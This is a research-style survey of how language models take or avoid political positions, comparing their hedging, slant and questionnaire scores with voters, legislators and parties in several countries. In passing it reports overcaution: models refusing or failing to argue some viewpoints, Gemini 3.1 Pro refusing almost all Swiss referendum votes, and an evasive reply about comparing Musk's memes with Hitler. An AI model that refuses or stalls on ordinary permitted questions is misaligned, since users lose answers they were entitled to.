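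Party labels made vagueness more useful. Respondents placed a vague candidate from their own party 0.32 of a step closer to themselves than the midpoint of the stated range, and one from the other party 0.11 of a step further away, though the second difference could be chance. When the same people saw a precise and a vague version of a candidate from their own party, vagueness gained the candidate 5.3 percentage points. It made no net difference when the candidate came from the other party. This fits Jensen's idea of projection, although the 5.3 points come from only 114 comparisons.

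Later experiments are less encouraging for vague candidates. Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, repeated the design in another country and again found voters indifferent when a party had a known range of possible positions. But voters turned away from a party when they had to work out its position from a written description and could not tell what the possibilities were. Simas, in *Medicare for All, Some, or None*, found that Kamala Harris's unclear healthcare position in the 2020 Democratic primary gave her little or no advantage over two leading rivals, and hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents. Krupnikov and Ryan (2017), in *Choice vs. Action*, found that people sometimes said they preferred an ambiguous candidate but were unwilling to pay to vote for one. Vagueness seems to do candidates little harm in many settings, but that doesn't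 mean voters like it.

### Adding a hedge to the five raters

A hedge can win under preference training if raters dislike it only slightly. We can add a hedge to the example with three raters at 1, two at 6, and answers at 1, 3 and 10. Every rater dislikes the hedge as much as she would dislike an answer at a fixed distance h from her ideal point.

When h is 1.5, the raters at 1 rank answer 1 first, followed by the hedge, answer 3 and answer 10. The raters at 6 rank the hedge first, followed by answers 3, 10 and 1. When h is 2.5, the only change is that the raters at 1 prefer answer 3 to the hedge.

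| Answer | Average win rate when h = 1.5 | Average win rate when h = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hedge | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

When h is 1.5, the hedge wins, although three of the five raters prefer answer 1 to it. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores put the hedge about 0.78 above answer 1, so the reward model predicts that the hedge wins 69% of their comparisons, when the true figure is 40%. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the hedge against answer 1 by about 2,400. When h is 2.5, answer 3 wins. The switch comes at h = 2, the distance between the three raters at 1 and answer 3. Training favors the hedge only while raters mind it little enough, which here means that the majority minds it less than the compromise, answer 3.

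Polarisation can lead raters to favour a hedge even when they find it more unsatisfying. If their choices are noisy and dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance, the answer with the lowest average dissatisfaction wins. Answer 1 has an average distance of 2, so the hedge wins whenever h is below 2. Moving the two raters at 6 out to 11 doubles the average distance to 4, so the hedge then wins whenever h is below 4.

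Training on majority votes still favours answer 1, which also beats the hedge. A position beats the hedge in a majority vote when more than half the raters are within h of it. Three of the five raters have 1 as their ideal point, so answer 1 wins however small h is. Opinion is more scattered among the five people who prefer different minimum wages. The narrowest range that includes three of them runs from $7 to $10, so if h is below $1.50, no figure is within h of three people. The hedge then beats every figure, so scattered opinion can make it a Condorcet winner.

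Treating h as fixed is a simplification, because how heavily raters penalize hedging varies with the question. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was up to the individual to decide. The political economist Andrew Hall recounts the episode in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) and calls this sort of reply "mealy-mouthed". Google quickly fixed it. Few raters in any party would be lenient toward a hedge on that question, but many might be on the minimum wage, where a person can find both sides' arguments useful without changing her mind.

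### Do people prefer two-sided answers?

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published the largest study of how people see political answers from language models. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments, or 18 each. They compared pairs of answers for partisan slant without seeing the models' names.

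Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that respondents from both parties thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats saw one in seven, but Republicans thought the slant was stronger. Respondents saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, which had the least. They saw the second most in models from xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which advertises unbiased output.

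One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba clearly recommended abolition because executions allow no second chance. It did not mention victims' families or deterrence, which a supporter of the death penalty would look for, and respondents judged its answer left-leaning.

The researchers then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides" more often. A Google model's answer on the death penalty included strong arguments for each position and a note that the states remain divided. Respondents saw less slant in the neutral answers, rated them higher in quality and trusted them more. They were also more willing to use the models that wrote these answers, though the increase among Republicans was modest.

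The study was designed to measure perceived slant, and calling an answer left-leaning doesn't show whether a respondent likes it. The questions about quality and trust are closer to what a rater judges. But the instruction changed several things at once, including the arguments, the tone and how often the model hedged, so hedging may not explain the whole effect. Respondents who had to look for slant may also have judged quality by how little of it they found. A rater working through ordinary requests isn't told to look for slant, and might prefer a short answer that takes a position.

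Hall's later account, which covers models released up to late summer 2025, compares slanted and unslanted answers more directly. It groups answers by whether respondents saw them as leaning Republican, leaning Democratic or not slanted. Partisans rated the quality of answers slanted their own way higher than other people did. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher than slanted ones. This suggests that h, from the five-rater example, is small, and for many people it may be negative.

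This still isn't a clean test of hedging, because people who agree with a firm answer may call it fair, so some of the answers counted as unslanted may be firm ones that their readers liked. A better experiment would give each person two equally well-written answers to the same question, one arguing for that person's own view and one presenting both sides, and ask only which is better.

The evidence also concerns human judgments, while many companies use AI feedback. Hall reports that when language models grade answers for political bias, their grades often differ from the public's. A model that grades answers for training might therefore reward hedges that people find evasive, or accept answers that people find slanted.

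### How often models hedge, and how often they refuse

Studies that group hedging and refusal together as neutral cannot show which of the two training rewards. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) separate avoidance from political slant by first modeling whether a language model avoids a question, then estimating its ideological position from the questions it answers. This keeps them from classifying a model as centrist when it avoids many questions but takes strong positions on the rest.

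The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports a June 2026 Washington Post test that sorted six chatbots' answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7%. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 50% for Arya, a model that the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles.

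Two-sided answers made up the remaining 57% of Claude's responses and about 17% of GPT-5.5's. For both models, as for Gemini, one-sided and two-sided answers together account for nearly all responses, so when these models avoided taking a side, they almost always did it by presenting both sides rather than by refusing to answer.

The Post's instructions made that harder. They limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and, in one sentence, called it an essay. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, got similar results with the same prompt and then removed the restrictions in stages. The last stage also dropped questions about fringe positions, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. It kept only questions where at least 30% of Democrats supported the left-leaning answer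 and at least 30% of Republicans supported the right-leaning one.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's test | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

In the last row, GPT-5.5 gave both sides 81% of the time and Claude always did. The 80% figure thus describes what GPT-5.5 leaves out when it has only 30 words, and is a poor guide to ordinary conversation. The results also suggest that how much a hedge weakens an answer depends on the answer's length. In 30 words, a second side takes up space that the first side needs, while in 300 words there is room for both.

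An answer can present both sides and still favour one. The replication rescored the answers from the last row for whether they favoured the left-leaning arguments and whether they took the right-leaning ones seriously. It found that 73% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned left at least slightly, though only 21% failed to take the right-leaning arguments seriously. For Claude, 30% leaned left, and all of its answers took the right-leaning arguments seriously.

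Language models, including a newer one from each of the two companies, did this scoring, so Hall's warning about such judges applies. One of the judges matched the Post's own labels in 178 of 180 cases on the simpler task of sorting answers by whose arguments they contain. Slant that comes from emphasis is harder to judge, so the rescored percentages are less certain than the ones in the table.

### Views that models will not voice

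Another way to study avoidance is to ask a model for a view it wouldn't normally offer. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) borrows the concept of the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable to express. It maps the equivalent range for 27 models with the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 statements to place people on two scales, economic left to right and authoritarian to libertarian.

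Each model wrote an essay on every statement, once without a role and again in roles such as an economically right-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo then rated how far each essay agreed with the statement. On a sample of 248 essays, its ratings matched the researchers' 90% of the time when reduced to two categories. A model's window is the share of the map that its answers cover across all these roles.

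The windows ranged from 0.3% of the map for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and they often grew from one generation to the next. Meta's went from 1.7% with Llama 2 to 50.6% with Llama 4, and OpenAI's from 23.6% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 62.5% with GPT-5-mini. But most models refused or failed to argue for authoritarian positions, or for economically right-wing and socially liberal views. Most did write essays from the far left-liberal corner when asked.

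A model's window and its usual position vary separately. Without a role, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 both scored within one point of the centre on scales from −10 to 10, but GPT-4's window covered 45.1% of the map and DeepSeek-V2's only 5.6%. A user who asked both models direct questions might find them equally moderate, and would see the difference only by asking for an argument from one end of the scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the widest window but scored about five points left of centre on economics and about five towards the liberal end on social questions.

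A model may have a small window because it refuses the role, accepts it but writes a neutral essay anyway, or does not know how to argue the position well. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi write "unwilling or unable" because the window's area does not show which cause applies. They also ran most models at the setting that minimises randomness, so they may have missed views that a model would express on a second attempt.

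The gaps are lopsided. If raters simply disliked strong political claims, training should have made all the extremes about equally hard to reach. A preference for caution could still make some extremes harder to reach than others if raters, or the written rules that guide AI feedback, treat those extremes as more harmful. This is plausible for authoritarian positions, since an essay defending them may resemble content that safety training discourages. It is a weaker explanation for the gap at free-market economics combined with social liberalism, which is a fairly common view in American politics.

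### Where models are not bland

In the Post's test, the share of two-sided answers ranged from about 17% for GPT-5.5 to 93% for Gemini, on the same questions and under the same word limit. That gap is too large to blame on disagreement among Americans, which every company faces. If disagreement among raters made training converge on the least objectionable answer, models from different companies should hedge at similar rates. The companies may use different raters and mixtures of drafts, and they write their own rules on neutrality.

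The answers on the death penalty are hard to explain as compromises. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued against it, although the Decoder notes that Gallup's polls have shown majority support among Americans for decades. American opinion might be the wrong comparison for models with users and raters around the world, but training that rewarded avoiding objections would still have favoured answers that gave both sides.

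Models can also hedge where a plain answer would offend fewer people. On the question about conquering territory, Gemini was the only one of the six models to offer an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the US economy. The LessWrong replication notes that this isn't a standard conservative position, so most people in both parties might well have preferred a simple no. A habit of giving both sides minimises offence when a question divides people fairly evenly, but not when nearly everyone agrees.

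## Where do current models stand compared with voters and politicians?

A model that hedges in conversation will often pick a side when a survey offers only "support" and "oppose". Researchers can then compare its answers with those of people given the same choice, but the result depends on which people they choose. A model can look moderate next to members of Congress and strongly liberal next to American voters. If preference training moves a model toward the median view, the relevant median is the raters'. Researchers rarely know who the raters were, so most studies compare models with voters or parties instead.

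### Putting models and people on one scale

Ideal-point estimation needs a table of votes. Aldahoul and colleagues built one from 1,221 floor votes since 2007, with a row for each of 1,327 members of Congress. They then told 43 language models to pretend to be members of the House of Representatives, described each bill, asked for a vote, and added each model's votes as another row.

A program called W-NOMINATE turns the table into a map, with one point for each politician and two for each bill, one for passing and one for failing. Assuming that people usually vote for the nearer outcome, with some random error, it adjusts all the points to fit the recorded votes as well as possible. It does this without any labels for which bills are liberal.

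The researchers did much the same with 1,749 Supreme Court cases and 16 justices, on a single dimension. For voters they used 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, and a method called principal components analysis. It gives each question a weight w and adds up a person's weighted answers:

score = w₁ × answer₁ + w₂ × answer₂ + … + w₄₆ × answer₄₆

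The method picks the weights that spread people's scores as widely as possible, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. Questions whose answers are correlated, such as those on guns and abortion, get large weights, and a question unrelated to the others gets a small one. The resulting score accounts for only 32% of the variation in voters' answers.

### Moderate beside Congress, liberal beside voters

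On the main dimension of the congressional map, Democrats and Republicans barely overlap, and the models are spread across nearly the whole gap between them. Even the most conservative models, including GPT-5.4, are to the left of the typical Republican. Aldahoul and colleagues also say that models are very liberal on a second dimension, which concerns civil rights. But they say the positive end of that axis is conservative, yet place the models both above the Republicans and on the liberal side of the Democrats. The claim is hard to rely on until they resolve this inconsistency.

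Every model is to the left of Chief Justice John Roberts. Most agree about equally often with Republican and Democratic appointees to the Supreme Court, partly because many of the court's decisions are unanimous.

On the survey, by contrast, every model has a negative score. Strong Democrats average about −3 on its scale and strong Republicans about +4.2. Several models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 27B, are well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Claude 4.6 Sonnet is among the most conservative, but it is only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

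Models fall between the parties in Congress partly because the parties are so far apart that even a model well to the left of most voters can land between them. Another reason is that bill descriptions rarely make clear which side is the liberal one. Suppose a model votes with the Democrats whenever the description makes this clear, which is half the time, and otherwise votes at random. It will side with the Democrats on 75% of the votes that divide the parties, which places it between the two parties even though it sided with Republicans only by chance.

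The models rank differently on bills than on the survey, which supports this explanation. GLM 5 Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is among the most conservative models on bills and among the most liberal on the survey, while Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE is the reverse. Llama 3.2 1B is one of the most liberal on bills, but its votes were no more consistent than chance when the researchers shuffled the answer options. The survey questions state policies plainly, so they are probably the better guide to a model's position.

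### The gap on each issue

Aldahoul and colleagues also scored each issue separately, with 0 for the average strong Democrat and 1 for the average strong Republican. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions are to the left of 0 and about 3% are to the right of 1. The table compares the median voter in 2022 with the median of the 39 models they list. They left out four others because of refusals or unstable answers.

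| Issue | Median voter | Median model |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 |
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 |
| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Policing | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.36 |

On guns and abortion, the median model is almost exactly where the median voter is. The match on abortion is partly a coincidence, because models range from −0.69 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 1.94 (Qwen 3.5 35B) and few are close to the median voter. On healthcare and spending, the models are very close to one another but far from the median voter. On taxes, which the researchers scored from the 2024 survey, most models are at or to the right of the median voter.

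The gaps on healthcare and spending are too large to be explained by a general pull towards the median voter, and the results on guns and taxes don't fit a uniform preference for the left. However, each issue in the 2022 survey has only four to eight questions, so one changed answer can change a model's score a lot.

### Do strong positions cancel out?

In Aldahoul and colleagues' survey results, models are about as consistent as strong partisans and more consistent than the median voter. The variance of a model's answers, their measure of inconsistency, averages 0.60, compared with 0.61 for strong partisans and 0.79 for the median voter. These results fit poorly with their conclusion that models only seem moderate because strong positions on different issues offset one another, as they do in many moderate voters.

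Because this variance depends only on the average answer, it can be converted into the share of answers that go against the respondent's overall lean. A variance of 0.60 means that share is about 18%, or eight or nine of the 46 answers. For the median voter it is about 27%, or 12 or 13 answers. If a model's positions cancelled out, the share would be close to half and the variance close to 1. By this test, the typical model is therefore a fairly consistent liberal, not a moderate of any kind.

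The votes on bills and cases look more mixed. The researchers coded whether a model sided with the usual Republican or the usual Democratic vote, and found a median variance of 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for cases. They describe both as roughly an even split, which is right for the cases, but a variance of 0.66 corresponds to a split of about 79% to 21%. Much of the scatter could also be guesswork rather than strong opposing views, since the researchers note that the liberal side is seldom obvious from the text.

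Strong positions do offset one another in some models. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scores 1.05 on gun control and 0.70 on abortion, but −0.21 on healthcare and −0.24 on spending. Its average over the eight issues is 0.34, close to the median voter's 0.30, but the model is far from the median voter on half of them. GPT-4o, by contrast, is level with or to the left of strong Democrats on all eight.

### Answers to real users' questions

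People seldom ask a chatbot to pretend to be a voter, so Aldahoul and colleagues also took 1,019 political conversations from the logs of American ChatGPT users. They asked five newer models each user's opening question. Three other models then labeled each answer conservative, neutral or liberal, and the majority label was final. All three gave valid labels for 883 of the conversations.

| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
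|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT answers (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |

Every model still leans liberal on balance, but between 64% and 81% of the answers count as neutral. A model that answers like a strong Democrat in a forced-choice survey may therefore show little of that lean in ordinary use. "Neutral" here means rated neutral by three language models, which agreed with one another only modestly. No voters answered these questions, so the results can't be compared with a median voter.

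### The middle of Swedish politics

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models on Swedish politics with tasks people might give a chatbot. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 kinds of request, such as a short speech or a LinkedIn post. Each request had a neutral, a positive and a negative version, which produced 148,302 texts across the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text from −2 (wholly against the proposal) to +2 (wholly for it), with 0 for a balanced text. The researchers had not yet finished checking these ratings against human coders.

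A model's position on an issue is its average rating over the neutral requests. For 97 of the issues, the researchers also had the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties from online voting guides. The table gives the average distance between each of three models and each party, with the parties ordered from left to right.

| Party | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ChatGPT | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
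| Left Party | 1.72 | 1.78 | 1.92 |
| Green Party | 1.54 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| Social Democrats | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| Centre Party | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.66 |
| Liberals | 1.57 | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Moderates | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Christian Democrats | 1.79 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Sweden Democrats | 1.72 | 1.68 | 1.57 |

All six models are closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models are usually close to the centre of Swedish politics.

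The distances only weakly support that. The voting guides record each party as −2, −1, +1 or +2 and never as 0, so a balanced text is closest to whichever party answered most mildly. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, three parties are at +2, four are at −2 and the Liberals are at −1. A model that wrote only balanced texts would be closest to the Liberals on this issue without expressing their view. This matters most for ChatGPT, which wrote mainly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues.

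The neutral requests also seem to invite agreement; one is for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model wrote mainly opposing texts on any issue, and models sometimes supported conflicting proposals. For example, the models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. A model that supports most proposals will be closer to the parties that support more of them, whatever those parties' politics. The study shows that the models don't clearly favour one party when they write, but it can't show that they hold middle positions.

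It also does not include a survey of voters. The four parties that backed the government until the September 2026 election are all to the right of the Social Democrats. Together they had a narrow majority in parliament, so the median legislator was also to the right of the Social Democrats. If the small differences in distance are meaningful, most of the models were slightly left of that median.

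Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar test in the United States found all models closer to the Democrats. They suggest that Sweden's more left-leaning politics explains the contrast. This is plausible, since public healthcare is much less divisive there.

### German voting advice and European parliaments

Before each national election, a German public agency publishes the Wahl-O-Mat, which compares a user's answers to 38 statements with the parties' official positions. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave the 2025 version to several openly available models. A model's agreement with a party is the average over all statements of

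1 − |party's answer − model's answer| / 2

where yes is 0, neutral is 1 and no is 2. The researchers then imagined a parliament that shares out its seats in proportion to the model's agreement with each party. They averaged the seats on a scale from −1 for the Left to +1 for the far-right AfD, with the Social Democrats at −0.5, the Greens at 0 and the centre-right CDU/CSU at +0.5.

All the models came out left of zero, by an average of 9% for the smallest, 14% for medium-sized ones and 22% for the largest. Exler and colleagues put the real parliament 37% to the right, though applying their formula to the seats won in 2025 gives about 21%. Neither figure is comparable with the models' scores, because each seat counts toward one party, while a model's agreement is spread over all five. Suppose a model agreed with the Left on everything, with the Social Democrats and Greens 75% of the time,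 with the CDU/CSU 40% and with the AfD 30%. It would score only 27% to the left, so by that standard the largest models' 22% is a strong lean.

With the parties in this order, the CDU/CSU holds the middle seat in the parliament elected in 2025. The models agreed more with left-leaning parties than with right-leaning ones, so they were to the left of the median legislator and probably the median voter.

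A model that leans left in its own answers can still recommend right-wing parties too often. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) tested a model that recommended a party to German voters based on their views. It recommended the AfD to 29% of them, although just under 15% of the sample supported that party. When it erred, it usually picked the wrong party within the correct ideological bloc.

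Parliamentary votes provide many more items than a questionnaire. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the persuasive preambles and asked models to vote on what each motion proposed. Most of the models were small or old by 2026 standards, such as Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o mini.

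The researchers placed the models on two scales, one economic and one social, on which experts had already rated the parties. They fitted a regression that predicts a party's expert ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. In the Netherlands, this put the models near the middle of both scales and made them far more socially traditional than the progressive parties. But the models' votes matched those of left-wing and green parties most often and those of the far right least often. In Norway and Spain too, the models agreed most with the left and least with the right.

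Neither measure is fully reliable. A model that votes inconsistently can end up nearer the middle of the map, and one that supports most motions will agree with whichever parties do the same. The comparison also gives each party equal weight, however many people voted for it. In the Netherlands, the models agreed least with two far-right parties, one of which, the PVV, won the most seats in the 2023 election. So a model in the middle of the party system could still be well to the left of the Dutch electorate.

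Chen and colleagues also tested whether a party's name affects the vote by attributing the same motion to each party in turn. Naming a right-wing party usually reduced support, most clearly for GPT-4o mini, which showed the pattern in all three countries. Naming a left-wing party had smaller and less consistent effects. Some of the apparent left lean in other tests could therefore be a reaction to cues about who supports a policy.

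### How alike are models from different companies?

Models from competing companies often give the same answers. In the American survey, 32 of the 39 models have exactly the same score on healthcare, and 29 have the same score on government spending. The models in each group almost certainly answered every question on that issue identically.

In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues correlated the models' positions with one another across all 107 issues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models' positions follow the same pattern perfectly. Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral each have an average correlation of about 0.8 with the other models. ChatGPT's average is 0.77, but its positions are much closer to zero because it hedges more. Grok's average is 0.63.

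Grok differs from the other five models mainly on immigration, sentencing and gender. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, it averaged +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. It also wrote more favourably than they did about deporting foreigners for minor offences and about life sentences for teenagers. It opposed a third legal gender and strongly supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act, so its answers on gender were consistent, unlike those of the other models.

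The American results are similar. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are slightly to the right of the average strong Republican on gun control, but have the same liberal scores as most other models on healthcare and spending. In the replayed ChatGPT conversations, Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice, so its answers nearly balanced overall, though it gave fewer neutral answers than most other models. Grok is a much better example of offsetting positions than the typical model in the survey.

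The difference has lasted through several versions. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) ranked 20 chat models by combining four measures, including how closely their wording resembled that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. All 20 leaned left, and an early version of Grok leaned second least. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, links Grok's positions to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. That seems likely, although the study didn't test it.

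Chinese models don't form a group of their own. DeepSeek's positions on Swedish issues closely resemble those of Claude and Gemini, and DeepSeek R1 had the median score among the models that Exler and colleagues tested in Germany. In the American survey, GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B were far to the left of strong Democrats on spending and to the right of strong Republicans on abortion. GLM 5 Turbo's scores may be unreliable, because it took a side on only 19% of the questions when the researchers reworded the prompt. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) reports a similar problem with DeepSeek V3, which gave clear answers to the Wahl-O-Mat only when told to act as a voter.

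These tests cover American and European policy, where a Chinese developer has little reason to impose a position on its models. The models might differ more on questions about Taiwan or the Chinese Communist Party.

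## How much does the answer depend on the test and on who asks?

Like GLM 5 Turbo, other models give answers that depend on how researchers ask the question. The answer options, the language of the question and any hint about who is asking can all change a model's measured position. If a score mostly reflects these features, we can learn little from it about preference training.

### Forcing a model to choose

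The Political Compass Test offers four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral one. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that 10 of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed, all of which had given the test to language models, had instructed the models to pick an option. They then gave the test to ten models without that instruction. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth did so for only one of the 62 statements. The model that picked options most often, a version of Mistral 7B, still failed to pick one for about a quarter of the statements.

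Two of the researchers read 100 of these invalid answers. In 63 the model argued both sides, in 22 it argued one side, and in 6 it refused. Forcing a choice therefore mostly turns hedges into positions. The forced-choice result may still predict how the model answers a user who demands a yes or no, but it is a poor predictor of how the model answers when it isn't forced to choose.

Small changes in wording also moved the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. Across ten near-identical wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

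Röttger and colleagues then removed the multiple-choice options and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts. On about a third of the statements, each model mostly agreed when given options and mostly disagreed when writing freely. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. This one-sided pattern suggests that the models tend to agree when given options, or to disagree in essays, more than it suggests a change in their politics.

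The habit affects models' political scores because the test is unbalanced. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, count 25 social statements for which agreeing is the authoritarian answer and 10 for which it is the libertarian one. A model that starts disagreeing with everything will therefore look more libertarian, and most of the changes on the social scale were in that direction. The essay prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so even this comparison doesn't show what they would have written without that instruction.

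Both models stayed on the left and libertarian side of the chart under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing a 2024 study by Rozado in which models leaned the same way on many different questionnaires. This agreement is fair evidence of which way the models lean but weaker evidence of how far, and questionnaires with the same format can share the same faults.

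Open questions have problems too. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* points out that one question in the Washington Post's test asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Few conservatives would say they oppose academic freedom, yet an answer in favour of it could count as left-leaning. The paper's replication of the test also varied the Post's instructions one at a time. Telling the model not to give "the essay" a title seemed to matter more than asking for a ninth-grade reading level, though the difference was within the margin of error. This may be because essays usually argue for one side.

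### When a score near zero is noise

Researchers can correct for some of these habits, but the correction makes a score near the center harder to interpret. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (September 2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, using 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and other prompt features.

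With the options in their standard order, a model that ignores the statements and always picks the first option scores 4.36 points from the centre of the social scale, which runs from −10 to 10. Debevc and colleagues therefore reversed the order of the options in half their prompts and, separately, the order of the letters or numbers that label them. Such a model then averages zero on both scales, as random guessing does. This is the same false balance that the base version of Mistral Nemo would have shown.

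To distinguish a moderate model from one that ignores the statements, the researchers counted how often each model's most likely answer was left-wing on economic questions or libertarian on social ones. A model that ignores the statements would score 50%. They also counted how often each model chose one of the two "strongly" options.

| Economic statements | Answers pointing left | "Strongly" answers |
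|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to be a centrist | 64% | 21% |

Gemma 3 1B scored close to zero overall because its answers, though mostly strong, had no consistent direction and cancelled out. It resembled the random respondents that Fowler and colleagues warned about in surveys of voters. When prompted to be centrist, the 27B model mostly gave milder answers that still leaned left.

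In both families, the lean grew with model size. Debevc and colleagues caution that larger models may simply answer more consistently, which would reveal a lean that noise hides in smaller models. This could also explain why the largest models leaned furthest left on the German questionnaire that Exler and colleagues used.

The models moved further left when they wrote an answer before choosing an option, by 0.65 points on economics in ordinary chat and by 1.91 when the Qwen models reasoned first. Only 12 prompts per model matched across the two formats, and the smaller shift could be due to chance. But Röttger and colleagues found that when models wrote freely, most changes on economics were to the right, so there is no general rule for correcting a multiple-choice score.

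### Swiss principles and Swiss referenda

Questionnaire items are mostly about proposals in the abstract. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared one such questionnaire with real decisions. Before the 2023 Swiss election, candidates filled in Smartvote, a 75-question survey. One question was whether to introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler gave the survey to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of parliament.

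Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss federal referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026, using the official voter booklets. The main test used only the short German summary of each proposal. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of these questions, which left eight models, each from a different company. Swiss parties publish a recommendation for most referenda, so he could count how often each model voted as a party advised.

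On the questionnaire, the models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Barmettler ordered the six main parties from left to right and correlated their position with the models' agreement. The average correlation on the questionnaire was −0.77, where −1 would mean that agreement falls with every step to the right. On the referenda it was +0.34, and most models agreed most with the Centre party or the Liberals, who are just to its right. On average, the eight models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the Centre on the questionnaire, and 22 points lower on the referenda.

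The models differed much more in how they voted.

| Model | Voted yes, in German | Same vote in all four languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 83% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 81% |
| Command A | 50% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 50% |

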